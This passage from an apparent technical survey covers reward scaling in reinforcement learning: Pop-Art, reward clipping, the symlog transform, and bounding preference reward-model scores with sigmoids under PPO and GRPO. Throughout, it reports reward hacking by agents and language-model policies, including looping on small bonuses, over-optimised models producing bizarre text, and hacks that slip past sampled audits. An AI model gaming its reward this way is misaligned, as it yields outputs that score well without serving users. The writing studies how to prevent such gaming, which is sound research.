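A change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would normally shift all the network's predictions, so Pop-Art adjusts the last layer's weights to cancel the shift. If the running statistics give each new target a weight of $\beta$, no normalised target can exceed $\sqrt{1/\beta - 1}$ in size, which is about 100 for $\beta = 0.0001$. This limit has the same form as the one on GRPO's advantages, with $1/\beta$ in place of the group size. The limit restrains the updates, but a ghost worth four pellets keeps that relative value because Pop-Art divides both by the same number.

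They tested three versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN, on 57 games. One version kept both kinds of clipping, one dropped both, and one dropped both and added Pop-Art. They took the median size of the gradient in each game and measured how widely these medians varied across 95% of the games. Without clipping, the range covered more than six orders of magnitude, so any single learning rate was far too high for some games or far too low for others. The range covered almost four orders of magnitude with clipping and less than two with Pop-Art, roughly from 1 to 20.

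The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games. Scores changed a lot in some games, but the median difference was only +0.4 percentage points on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. The mean difference was +34 points, mostly because of a few large gains. Scores in Gopher and Centipede improved greatly, and Frostbite rose from below 50% to nearly human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

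The Pop-Art agent did substantially worse than the clipped agent on Video Pinball, Star Gunner and Time Pilot. The reason is clearer in Time Pilot, where the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points at once and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more in the long run. Both agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so they planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead. Within that horizon the mothership was the better target, but clipping happened to remove its advantage by making it worth no more than any other target.

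The experiment removed reward clipping and error clipping together, so it can't show how much each removal contributed to the changes. But the counting argument does predict ghost-hunting when reward clipping is removed.

A later comparison was more favourable to clipping. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that, unlike DQN, learned a policy as well as value predictions. Learned components replaced several hand-set rules, with Pop-Art in place of reward clipping. The researchers swapped one component at a time and trained each version eight times per game. The version with clipping had a significantly higher median score across the Atari games than the one with Pop-Art. A version trained on raw rewards did very poorly, even though its optimiser rescaled the updates and capped the size of the gradient. But on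 several games, including Centipede, Pop-Art scored much higher because the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy.

Hessel and colleagues suggest that counting rewards is a good heuristic for many Atari games, and that clipping may also help in other ways, for instance by changing how the agent explores or how much risk it takes. They also found that a version with Pop-Art and no discounting did badly overall but beat leading agents at Bowling, so a short planning horizon may partly explain why those agents did poorly at that game.

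They also tested the fully learned agent and one with all the hand-set Atari rules on 28 simulated control tasks, without retuning either. The learned agent did much better. But this is weak evidence about the distortion that clipping causes, because rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so a clip at ±1 never changes them. Clipping also doesn't help when rewards are too small. In a separate toy problem, an agent without Pop-Art learned badly both when its rewards were much smaller than 1 and when they were much larger.

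### Compressing large values without making them equal

Another way to handle large scores is to squash them with a curve that never becomes flat. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, use

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

The square root compresses large values, and the small linear term keeps the slope from falling to zero. They apply $h$ to the predicted total of future rewards instead of to each reward. Their transformed Bellman operator computes the value network's target for taking action $a$ in state $x$ as

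$$(\mathcal{T}_h Q)(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,h\big(R + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}(Q(x',a'))\big)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the network's compressed prediction, $R$ the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $x'$ the next state. The inverse $h^{-1}$ turns the prediction for the next state back into points. The operator adds the reward in points and then compresses the sum again.

The order of these steps matters. Ignoring discounting, a ghost worth 100 points and four pellets worth 25 each have the same total value. If $h$ applied to each reward separately, the ghost would count as 10.05 and the pellets together as 17.4, so the agent would still prefer small gains. The operator applies $h$ to the total instead, so both plans have a compressed value of 10.05. Pohlen and colleagues prove that the operator does not change the best policy when the game is deterministic.

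The proof does not cover games with chance, because there the operator averages values after compressing them. Suppose a game ends after one move, and the choice is between a certain 40 points and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble is worth 50 points on average, but its average compressed value is 5.03, compared with 5.80 for the certain gain, so the agent takes the 40. With losses, the agent prefers the gamble. It would accept an even chance of losing 100 points to avoid a certain loss of 40, although the gamble loses more on average. An unbounded penalty can therefore still give too little weight to rare, large losses if training averages it after compression.

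Pohlen and colleagues' full system beat an average human player on 40 of 42 games. It also learned from expert demonstrations and planned about ten times further ahead than earlier agents, so the result isn't due to the operator alone. In *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018) added the operator to a different algorithm, A3C, and report better performance on a set of six games, both with and without pre-training on human play.

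DreamerV3, the agent that *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced, uses a stronger compression, the symmetric logarithm:

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

| Reward in points | 1 | 25 | 100 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at ±1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h$ | 0.42 | 4.35 | 10.05 | 55.0 |
| Symlog | 0.69 | 3.26 | 4.62 | 7.38 |

DreamerV3 learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The logarithm compresses its networks' prediction targets, and the inverse function converts the predictions back to the original units, so the agent still optimises the real score. Its value network makes categorical predictions, which means it assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values, spaced more widely as they get larger, and predicts their weighted average. The size of the updates depends on the probabilities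 and hardly at all on the size of the score. Because the averaging happens in the original units, the gamble above is again valued at 50 points.

With these techniques, the same settings work for Atari, robot control and Minecraft, and agents like DreamerV3 no longer clip rewards to ±1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats DreamerV3 as a representative agent of its kind and lists the symlog targets among the choices that stabilise its training.

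### Loops that collect a small reward

Toromanoff and colleagues found that some of their agents quickly learned to earn a small reward repeatedly and spent the rest of training doing so. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, so the agent collected the same bonus until time ran out. Very similar loops appeared in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites three of these games as examples of reward hacking.

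Clipping could encourage agents to loop, since it makes a small bonus count as much as a large one, but Toromanoff and colleagues did not test this. They list clipping and loops as separate reasons for poor scores, and they did not retrain the looping agents on raw rewards. They link the two only for Kangaroo, where the agent never tried to leave the first level, and say that clipping might make that problem worse.

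Discounting alone can produce such a loop. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 point every 20 steps forever or give that up for a bonus of 100 points that is 400 steps away. With a discount of 1% per step, the loop is worth 4.5 points and the bonus 1.8, so the agent would stay in the loop even with unclipped rewards. Clipping reduces the bonus to 1 point, which makes the loop worth more no matter how close the bonus is.

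Agents trained on raw rewards also develop narrow strategies. *Back to Basics* (2018) trained agents with evolution strategies and without reward clipping. Its best Space Invaders agent hit the high-value mothership every time it appeared. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where enemies appeared and collected points for each new one. The agent couldn't tell when the invincibility ended, and this strategy sometimes interfered with the game's main objective.

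Other loops come from the reward function itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment in which Atari agents trained on learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder on its way to a key. The learned critic rewarded reaching the top rung because success usually followed, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved back and forth below a suspect's window, earning learned reward without catching the suspect. As in the boat-racing game, a per-event cap would not have broken either loop. A language model can fall into a similar loop when it is rewarded for repeated reasoning steps.

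## Capping the score of a preference reward model

A preference reward model only estimates how good a response is, and its highest scores are its least reliable, so capping them may remove more error than information. In experiments, whether this happens has depended on where the cap is set, whether it stays there as the policy improves, and what the training algorithm does to the score afterwards. Clipping Atari rewards, by contrast, mostly discards correct information, because the emulator almost always reports the real change in the game's score.

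### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

For each pair of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, Bradley-Terry training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The slope of this loss is $-\sigma(-d)$, which shrinks as the lead $d$ grows but never reaches zero. If judges always prefer one kind of response, no finite lead minimises the loss, and the lead keeps growing for as long as training lasts. The preference data also give little information about the size of a large lead. At a lead of 5, the model predicts that about one judge in 150 will prefer the other response, and at a lead of 8, about one in 3,000. A developer would need hundreds of judgements on similar pairs to distinguish these rates, yet a policy earns 3 more points at a lead of 8 than at a lead of 5.

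RL also favors responses that the reward model overrates. A response's score is its real quality plus an error, and training reinforces high-scoring responses whether they are good or just have a large positive error. As quality gets harder to improve, more of the remaining gains in score come from error, especially if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme ones are fairly common.

Fu and colleagues measured where a reward model's scores stop matching quality. They converted each policy's lead over the starting model into an implied preference, $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and compared it with the policy's win rate as judged by a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3. The two agreed fairly well at first, but the win rate dropped suddenly once the implied preference passed 0.8, a lead of only 1.4 points. Their reward models picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs.

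Past that point, the outputs could be bizarre. After one pass over the training prompts with the unshaped score, one model answered a request for slides on chip design in aerospace with ornate prose about "celestial gardens". Another, asked for salty things to put in oatmeal, listed a few along with maple syrup, then recommended eight hours of sleep. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the log-sigmoid, measured milder shortcuts. Policies trained on a raw helpfulness score turned more of their answers into lists, and policies trained on a raw harmlessness score often told the user to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid did both much less often.

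### Five ways to limit the score

| Method | Reward used in training | Highest value | What moves the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ | $c$ | Nothing |
| Running clip | $\min(\mu+s, \max(\mu-s, r))$ | $\mu+s$ | The running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ |
| Min-max scaling | $\dfrac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}$ | 1 | Each new lowest or highest score |
| Centred log-sigmoid | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | 0 | Nothing |
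| Centred sigmoid | $\dfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(r-r^m_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | 1 | Nothing |

In the last two rows, $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Fu and colleagues call the centred sigmoid Preference as Reward (PAR), because $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a judge would prefer the new response to the reference. By default they average this probability over ten reference responses from the starting model.

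Centring matters because adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any of a reward model's preference predictions. A raw score of 5 may therefore be excellent on one prompt and ordinary on another, so a fixed ceiling limits scores early on some prompts and hardly affects them on others. Subtracting a reference score for the same prompt cancels the constant.

Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately. Centring alone made no difference, and a log-sigmoid with the reference set to zero on every prompt did worse than the raw score. Fu and colleagues likewise found that a sigmoid without references did much worse than one with a single reference response per prompt. Using one reference worked about as well as using ten.

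### Why adding log-sigmoids works like a logical AND

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from a stated goal. Call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The goal is a policy that keeps the starting model's habits, $\pi_0$, but favours responses that are likely to be good:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\; p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{u/\beta}$. This equals $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,p(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$ when $u = \log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the reward has to be $\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

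The same argument covers several goals at once. Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness, with leads $a$ and $b$ over their references. Then

$$\log\sigma(a) + \log\sigma(b) = \log\big[\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)\big],$$

which is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. This assumes that, for a given prompt and response, the judgement on one property is independent of the judgement on the other. The assumption fails if, say, raters who notice something harmful also mark the response down for helpfulness.

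Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses. The first beats its references 90% of the time on each property, while the second does so 99% of the time on one and 45% on the other. Their raw scores both add up to 4.39, because the second response's very high score makes up for its poor one. With log-sigmoids, the first response has a probability of 0.81 of being good on both properties and the second has 0.45, so training at $\beta = 1$ shifts the odds between them by a factor of 1.8 in favour of the first.

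The formula also limits how much a high score on one property can make up for a low score on the other. Each property contributes at most zero to the total, so a response can match the first one's total only if it has at least an 81% chance of being good on each property. With raw scores, a large enough lead on one property can make up for any shortfall on the other.

A sum of plain sigmoids penalizes very bad scores much less than a sum of log-sigmoids does. Suppose the chance that a response is good on harmlessness falls from 5% to 0.01%. The sum of sigmoids falls by 0.05, and raising helpfulness from 50% to 55% makes up the loss. The sum of log-sigmoids falls by 6.2, while the most that helpfulness can add from 50% is 0.69. Capping the reward only at the top therefore keeps the penalty for severe failures large, whereas squashing it at both ends leaves little further penalty once the response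 is already bad. Fu and colleagues trained on one reward model's preference score at a time, so their results for the sigmoid don't test this trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

Wang and colleagues sum the log-sigmoids without weights and adjust the references instead. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that score saturate earlier, so training concentrates on harmlessness.

### One pass of training with each limit

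Fu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, mainly on Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model. They fine-tuned it on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback-Binarized, a dataset of about 33,000 preference pairs, and trained a reward model from the same base. They then ran PPO for one pass over the prompts, with a low KL weight of 0.005. They used DeepSeek-V3 as the judge to compare the results with the fine-tuned starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instructions. The win rates below correct for the judge's bias toward long answers, and 50% means no change.

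| Reward | Win rate after one epoch | Win rate at best checkpoint | Final answer length (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unshaped score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2.2 |
| Mean and standard deviation scaling | 0.0% | 69.9% | 3.5 |
| Running clip | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3.4 |
| Centred log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1.7 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1.3 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1.3 |

The "best checkpoint" is the saved version with the highest win rate on a separate test set, so the sigmoid run's final version could score slightly higher on the benchmark than its best checkpoint. Gaps of a point or two between methods therefore mean little. The first three runs clearly collapsed, and results on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, showed the same pattern. On its 10-point scale for conversations, the unshaped run fell from 4.6 to 1.9, while the sigmoid run rose to 5.1.

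Fu and colleagues also tried three changes to the reward model itself. Averaging the weights of five reward models gave a final win rate of 60.7%. Separating out the length-dependent part of the score gave 0%, as did penalizing squared scores during reward model training. The penalty discourages large scores, but the policy can still find outputs that get them.

The runs with the unshaped score, mean and standard deviation scaling, the running clip and the log-sigmoid all began to deteriorate when the average raw score reached roughly 6. The min-max and sigmoid runs never scored that high. To test whether high scores caused the deterioration, Fu and colleagues trained for two epochs with fixed score ceilings, such as 5.0, and with heavier KL penalties. Lowering the ceiling reduced reward hacking. So did raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the raw score and raised the win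 rate. The sigmoid reached about the same raw scores as the heavier KL penalty but won more often, so its benefit did not come only from keeping the score low.

However, a bound alone was not enough to prevent reward hacking. With a delayed sigmoid, $\sigma(3(x-3))$, which has the same limits of 0 and 1, the policy learned slowly at first and later hacked the reward. This curve is steepest at a lead of 3, where the implied preference is 95%, rather than at zero like the ordinary centred sigmoid. It therefore rewards improvements most in a region where the score has already stopped tracking quality.

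Fu and colleagues think that a bounded reward also helps the value network, because very large rewards make its targets vary widely and the resulting advantages unstable. Their loss curves were steadier with the sigmoid. They also offer a proof that, among curves rising from 0 to 1, the sigmoid gives the policy gradient the least variance. The proof minimises the average of $f(z)^2$ for a normally distributed $z$, but a flatter curve has a lower average, with 0.264 for $\sigma(z/2)$ against 0.293 for $\sigma(z)$. The case for the sigmoid in particular therefore rests on the experiments.

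DeepSeek-V3 judged all the runs, and Fu and colleagues report no check against human judges. The ranking of the better methods therefore depends on one AI judge, though a win rate near zero is hard to dispute.

### Why the running clip failed where a fixed ceiling helped

A running clip limits how far a response's score can exceed the current average, so the limit rises with the average. Suppose the limit is one standard deviation above the mean, and the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so no response can receive more than 1. Training makes responses near that limit more common, which raises the mean. If the standard deviation stays at 1, the limit is 2 when the mean reaches 1 and 7 when the mean reaches 6. The policy can always gain by scoring slightly above its current average. A fixed ceiling of 5 gives no extra reward for raising a score from 5 to 6, whatever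 the average is.

Fu and colleagues do not explain why the running clip failed, so drift is an inference, but it is consistent with this run passing the threshold of 6. A rerun with the clip frozen at its starting limits would test that inference.

Min-max scaling also has moving limits, yet it held up for the whole first epoch. The likely reason is that it strengthens the KL penalty. If $R$ is the range between the lowest and highest scores so far, then maximising

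$$\frac{r}{R} - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \quad\text{is the same as maximising}\quad r - \beta R\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With min-max scaling over a range of 20 points, a KL weight of 0.005 works like a weight of 0.1 on the raw score, the setting that helped in the KL test. The range can only grow, so each new record score reduces the scaled value of all later gains. This protection is accidental, and it wore off over two epochs, as min-max scaling lost its high win rate while the sigmoid kept it.

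Min-max scaling is also sensitive to outliers, because one extreme score squeezes the others into a narrow band. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, suggest that this explains the method's uneven results in their experiments, which used reward models to steer a fixed language model during generation.

It also matters whether a length penalty is applied before or after the cap. Fu and colleagues subtract 0.01 points for every token beyond 300 before applying the cap. A response with a lead of 8 that runs 400 tokens over drops to a lead of 4, but its sigmoid reward falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Under the running clip, a response three standard deviations above the mean can lose two of them to the length penalty without losing any reward. The clipped run's answers became very long, but so did the answers in the run with mean and standard deviation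 scaling, which has no cap, so something else must have driven the growth. Still, a designer who wants the penalty to keep its effect at high scores should subtract it after the cap.

### Why the log-sigmoid did better in its first tests

Wang and colleagues report much better results for the log-sigmoid than the 47.6% in the table. They trained PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using reward models with 220 million parameters. They repeated the training with a range of KL weights to compare policies at the same distance from the starting model. A much larger reward model and a PaLM 2 language model evaluated the outputs, and the log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every distance in both evaluations. It also produced fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones.

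Wang and colleagues also counted how often a response exceeded the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The sum of log-sigmoids met this standard more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores, even when the policy had moved too little for much reward hacking. It also did so without RL, when they drew up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. Both findings suggest that the AND effect contributes separately from the protection against hacking.

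The two studies agree more than they seem to, since the log-sigmoid also did far better than the raw score in the experiments of Fu and colleagues. At its best checkpoint it had the highest win rate of any method, but it then declined and ended slightly below the starting model. Wang and colleagues compared the two rewards at equal distance from the starting model, while Fu and colleagues measured performance after a fixed amount of training with a weak KL penalty. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used KL weights between about 0.02 and 0.14 with the log-sigmoid, so even their smallest weight was about four times the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used. This comparison is rough because the models and data differed.

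The choice of reference may explain why the log-sigmoid declined and the sigmoid did not. When a score is far above the reference, by $d$ points, both curves have a slope of about $e^{-d}$. But the log-sigmoid's reference is the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, while the sigmoid averages over ordinary samples, so the log-sigmoid starts to flatten at a higher score. Suppose the starting model's scores have a standard deviation of one point. At an implied preference of 80% over a typical response, where the score stopped tracking quality, the sigmoid's slope is 0.16 and the log-sigmoid's is 0.41, so the log-sigmoid still gives about two and a half times as much reward for a small further increase in score.

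The log-sigmoid also has no lower bound, so very bad samples can still give the value network extreme targets. Centring both curves on the same reference would show how much each difference matters. If the missing lower bound turned out to cause the instability, designers would have to choose between stable training and the steep penalties for severe failures that the AND effect depends on.

### Preserving quality without raising it

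All the methods in the table, including the unshaped score, reach between 69% and 72% at their best checkpoints. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid doesn't improve peak performance. It helps by keeping the policy near the peak. A developer who stopped the unshaped run at the right moment would get an equally good model, but finding that moment requires a judge outside the training loop, because the reward model's score keeps rising as quality collapses.

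Results on other models are mixed. The sigmoid worked with Meta's Llama3-8B on UltraFeedback and with Gemma2-2B on the HH-RLHF dialogue dataset. With Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF, the win rate stayed above 60% from step 10,000 to 30,000, but the policy showed signs of reward hacking toward the end. Fu and colleagues tested only an upper bound of 1.

Bounding the reward limits how far the best policy can move from the reference model. If the reward lies between 0 and $B$ and the KL weight is $\beta$, the best policy multiplies no output's probability by more than $e^{B/\beta}$, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $B/\beta$. Wang, Lin and colleagues prove a limit of this form and treat $B$ as a way to control reward hacking. A sigmoid caps the reward at 1, so with a KL weight of 0.005 the divergence can be as high as 200, and the policy could multiply an output's probability by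 $e^{200}$. This limit is too loose to explain why the sigmoid worked for Fu and colleagues. The flat part of the sigmoid probably slowed the policy enough that it didn't reach the bad outputs during the run, and if so, longer training could still reach them. The late decline of Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF is consistent with this explanation.

Within a given bound, the shape of the reward still matters. Wang, Lin and colleagues find that, if the original scores were correct, the reward between 0 and $B$ that would benefit the user most is a step function, which gives 0 to every response below a threshold and $B$ to every response above it. The best threshold for each prompt equals the average benefit the resulting policy delivers. Because a hard step is sensitive to small errors near the threshold, they smooth it into a sigmoid, which gives a separate argument for a curve like PAR's.

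In tests by Wang, Lin and colleagues, a plain ceiling did less well than a smoothed threshold. With Qwen3-8B on prompts from the SHP dataset, the model's average score was 2.95 before steering. One steering method raised it to 3.10 with the unshaped reward, 2.96 with a ceiling and 3.37 with the smoothed threshold. With another method, the ceiling gave 3.29, slightly above the unshaped reward's 3.26, and the smoothed threshold gave 3.40. The researchers attribute this to the ceiling treating merely acceptable responses the same as excellent ones. Because the same reward model steered and graded the text, they also had GPT-4 compare responses. It rated the smoothed threshold's responses as better than or equal to the unshaped reward's about 67% of the time. They left RL training for future work.

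### How group normalisation can undo a bound

Most of these results come from PPO. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of a bound. Suppose four responses to a prompt get bounded scores of 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996. Their mean is 0.993 and their standard deviation is 0.00224, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give exactly the same advantages.

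A soft bound has no effect in a group of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two scores, so any curve that preserves the ranking gives the same two advantages. Fu and colleagues note a similar effect in online DPO, where the reward model only picks the better of two responses.

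In GRPO runs on Gemma2-2B with groups of five, min-max scaling behaved like the raw score, as the formula implies, and the sigmoid did slightly better late in training. None of the runs showed rising scores with falling win rates, which Fu and colleagues attribute to GRPO's normalisation. Win rates did fall near the end, but the reward model's scores fell with them, so there was little reward hacking left for the sigmoid to prevent.

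The division amplifies noise when scores are close together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each score as true quality plus noise. If quality has a variance of 0.01 within a group and the noise has a variance of 0.04, then noise makes up 80% of the variance, and the division enlarges it along with the real differences in quality. In the paper's tests, which trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry-style reward, leaving out the division raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on a set of creative writing tasks from 61.1% to 68.1%. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

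The experiment did not use a capped score, but saturation creates the same condition by pushing good responses close together. The division weights each group by the inverse of its spread, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes, so a prompt on which all the responses are already excellent can affect the policy as strongly as one where some are good and others terrible. This interferes with one purpose of the log-sigmoid, which is to direct effort toward prompts where the policy does badly. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes the same amplification among failures. When every attempt at a task fails, a tiny bonus for something else becomes the only difference within the group, and the division turns it into full-size advantages.

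A hard ceiling keeps its effect after normalisation only when every response in the group reaches it, because identical rewards give no useful advantage, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes. If three of four responses reach a ceiling of 5 and the fourth scores 4.99, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored zero.

Developers can avoid amplifying small score differences by using Dr. GRPO, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages equal, up to a constant factor, those of RLOO, an older method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for that factor. Without the division, though, a saturated score produces small updates, which slows learning.

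Razin and colleagues observed this slowdown with RLOO. They took a high-quality reward model as the true measure of quality and made a copy that ranked every pair of responses identically but separated them less. With all scores on a common scale, the copy's reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on each. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. Across the reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. With longer training, however, the less accurate models could lose their advantage, because true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. A flatter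 score can therefore be the better choice, despite the slower start, if a run is long enough for reward hacking to set in.

Normalisation also weakens penalties that a designer deliberately made large. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studies training in which a strong but resource-intensive checker audits only some responses. To compensate for unchecked hacks, the designer can multiply the penalty for each caught hack by the inverse of the audit rate. Under GRPO, most of that increase disappears because normalisation limits the size of every advantage. Every other response in the group gets nearly the same positive advantage, including the hacks the checker missed.

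The paper works through an example group with four hacks and four honest failures. Adding up the hacks' advantages and dividing by the group size gives +0.468 without audits and −0.468 if the checker audits everything. With sampled audits and enlarged penalties, the expected figure is +0.016, so training still slightly reinforces hacking. Auditing whole groups and enlarging the correction after normalisation avoids this bias, because no later step scales the correction back down.

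## Classifier confidence used as a penalty

A preference reward model's score is unbounded unless a developer adds a limit. A classifier that estimates whether a response is harmful, breaks a rule or cheats on a test outputs a probability, which can't exceed 1. A penalty built from that probability therefore levels off where the classifier is most certain that something is wrong.

### Verdict, probability and log-odds

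The last layer of such a classifier usually computes an unbounded number $s$, the log-odds of a violation, and a sigmoid turns it into the probability $p$:

$$p = \sigma(s), \qquad s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A developer can subtract a fixed amount whenever $p$ passes a threshold (a yes/no verdict), or an amount proportional to $p$ or to $s$. The log-sigmoid can also be turned into a penalty, $-\log(1-p)$, which is close to zero for clean responses and close to $s$ for clear violations.

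| Penalty | $s=-8$ | $-4$ | $-2$ | $2$ | $4$ | $8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict at $p \ge 0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability $p$ | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.9997 |
| Log-odds $s$ | −8 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| $-\log(1-p)$ | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 4.018 | 8.0003 |

Suppose the penalty is ten times the classifier's probability that a response is harmful. Lowering the log-odds from 2 to −2 reduces the penalty by 7.6 points, but lowering them from 8 to 4 reduces it by only 0.18. If a harmful detail raises the log-odds from 4 to 8 and adds 0.2 points to the reward model's score, the policy does better by including it. If the penalty were ten times the log-odds, the same detail would increase the penalty by 40 points.

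Whether the flat top of a probability penalty is a mistake depends on what the classifier measures. Suppose all violations are equally harmful and the classifier is calibrated, so that 98% of the responses it scores at 0.98 really are violations. The expected harm of a response is then its score times the harm of one violation. Raising the score from 0.982 to 0.9997 increases both the expected harm and a probability penalty by less than 2%, but it doubles a log-odds penalty.

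The probability doesn't capture how severe a violation is, and the log-odds may not either, because they measure the classifier's confidence. An obvious, crude insult can score 8 in log-odds, while dangerous advice in careful language scores 2. Log-odds penalise worse violations more only to the extent that those violations are easier to recognise. Extreme log-odds are also hard to check against data, as are large leads in preference scores. If some violations are worse than others, training a critic to rate severity would account for that more directly than removing the sigmoid.

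### Two flat regions

When the penalty is the classifier's probability that an output is a violation, every output the classifier confidently flags gets close to the maximum penalty. The policy therefore gains little from making such an output less harmful, unless the change is large enough to lower the classifier's confidence substantially.

A yes-or-no verdict creates another region where the penalty is flat, below the classifier's threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, responses scored 0.49 and 0.01 both escape the penalty, so the policy gains nothing from being more careful and will drift toward 0.49 if riskier answers earn more reward. If the classifier is calibrated, about 490 of every 1,000 responses scored 0.49 are violations, compared with 10 of every 1,000 scored 0.01.

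A probability penalty has no threshold, but it also flattens near zero. A drop in log-odds from −4 to −8 corresponds to a drop from 18,000 violations per million responses to about 340, but at a weight of 10 it again changes the penalty by only 0.18 points. That may be enough for a minor fault. For a very serious one, the developer needs a larger weight, which also increases the penalty for every false alarm. A log-odds penalty keeps a constant slope on the safe side, which can make the policy too cautious.

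### The flat loss of a GAN generator

An older field ran into the same curve. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that an image is real. The generator minimises $\log(1-D)$. If $t$ is the discriminator's log-odds that the image is real, so that $D=\sigma(t)$, the slope of this loss is

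$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\big(1-\sigma(t)\big) = -\sigma(t).$$

Early in training, the generated images look obviously fake, and the discriminator confidently rejects them. At $t=-8$, the slope has magnitude 0.0003, so the generator learns almost nothing.

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had the generator maximise $\log D$, whose slope is $1-\sigma(t)$, or 0.9997 at the same point, about 3,000 times steeper than the original loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the change as maximising the log-probability that the discriminator is mistaken, instead of minimising the log-probability that it is correct. However, *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that the new loss causes very unstable updates when the discriminator is a noisy approximation of the best one.

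Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, removed the sigmoid instead. Their learned critic $f$ gives each image an unbounded score, and training widens the gap between the average scores of real and generated images:

$$\max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[f(x)],$$

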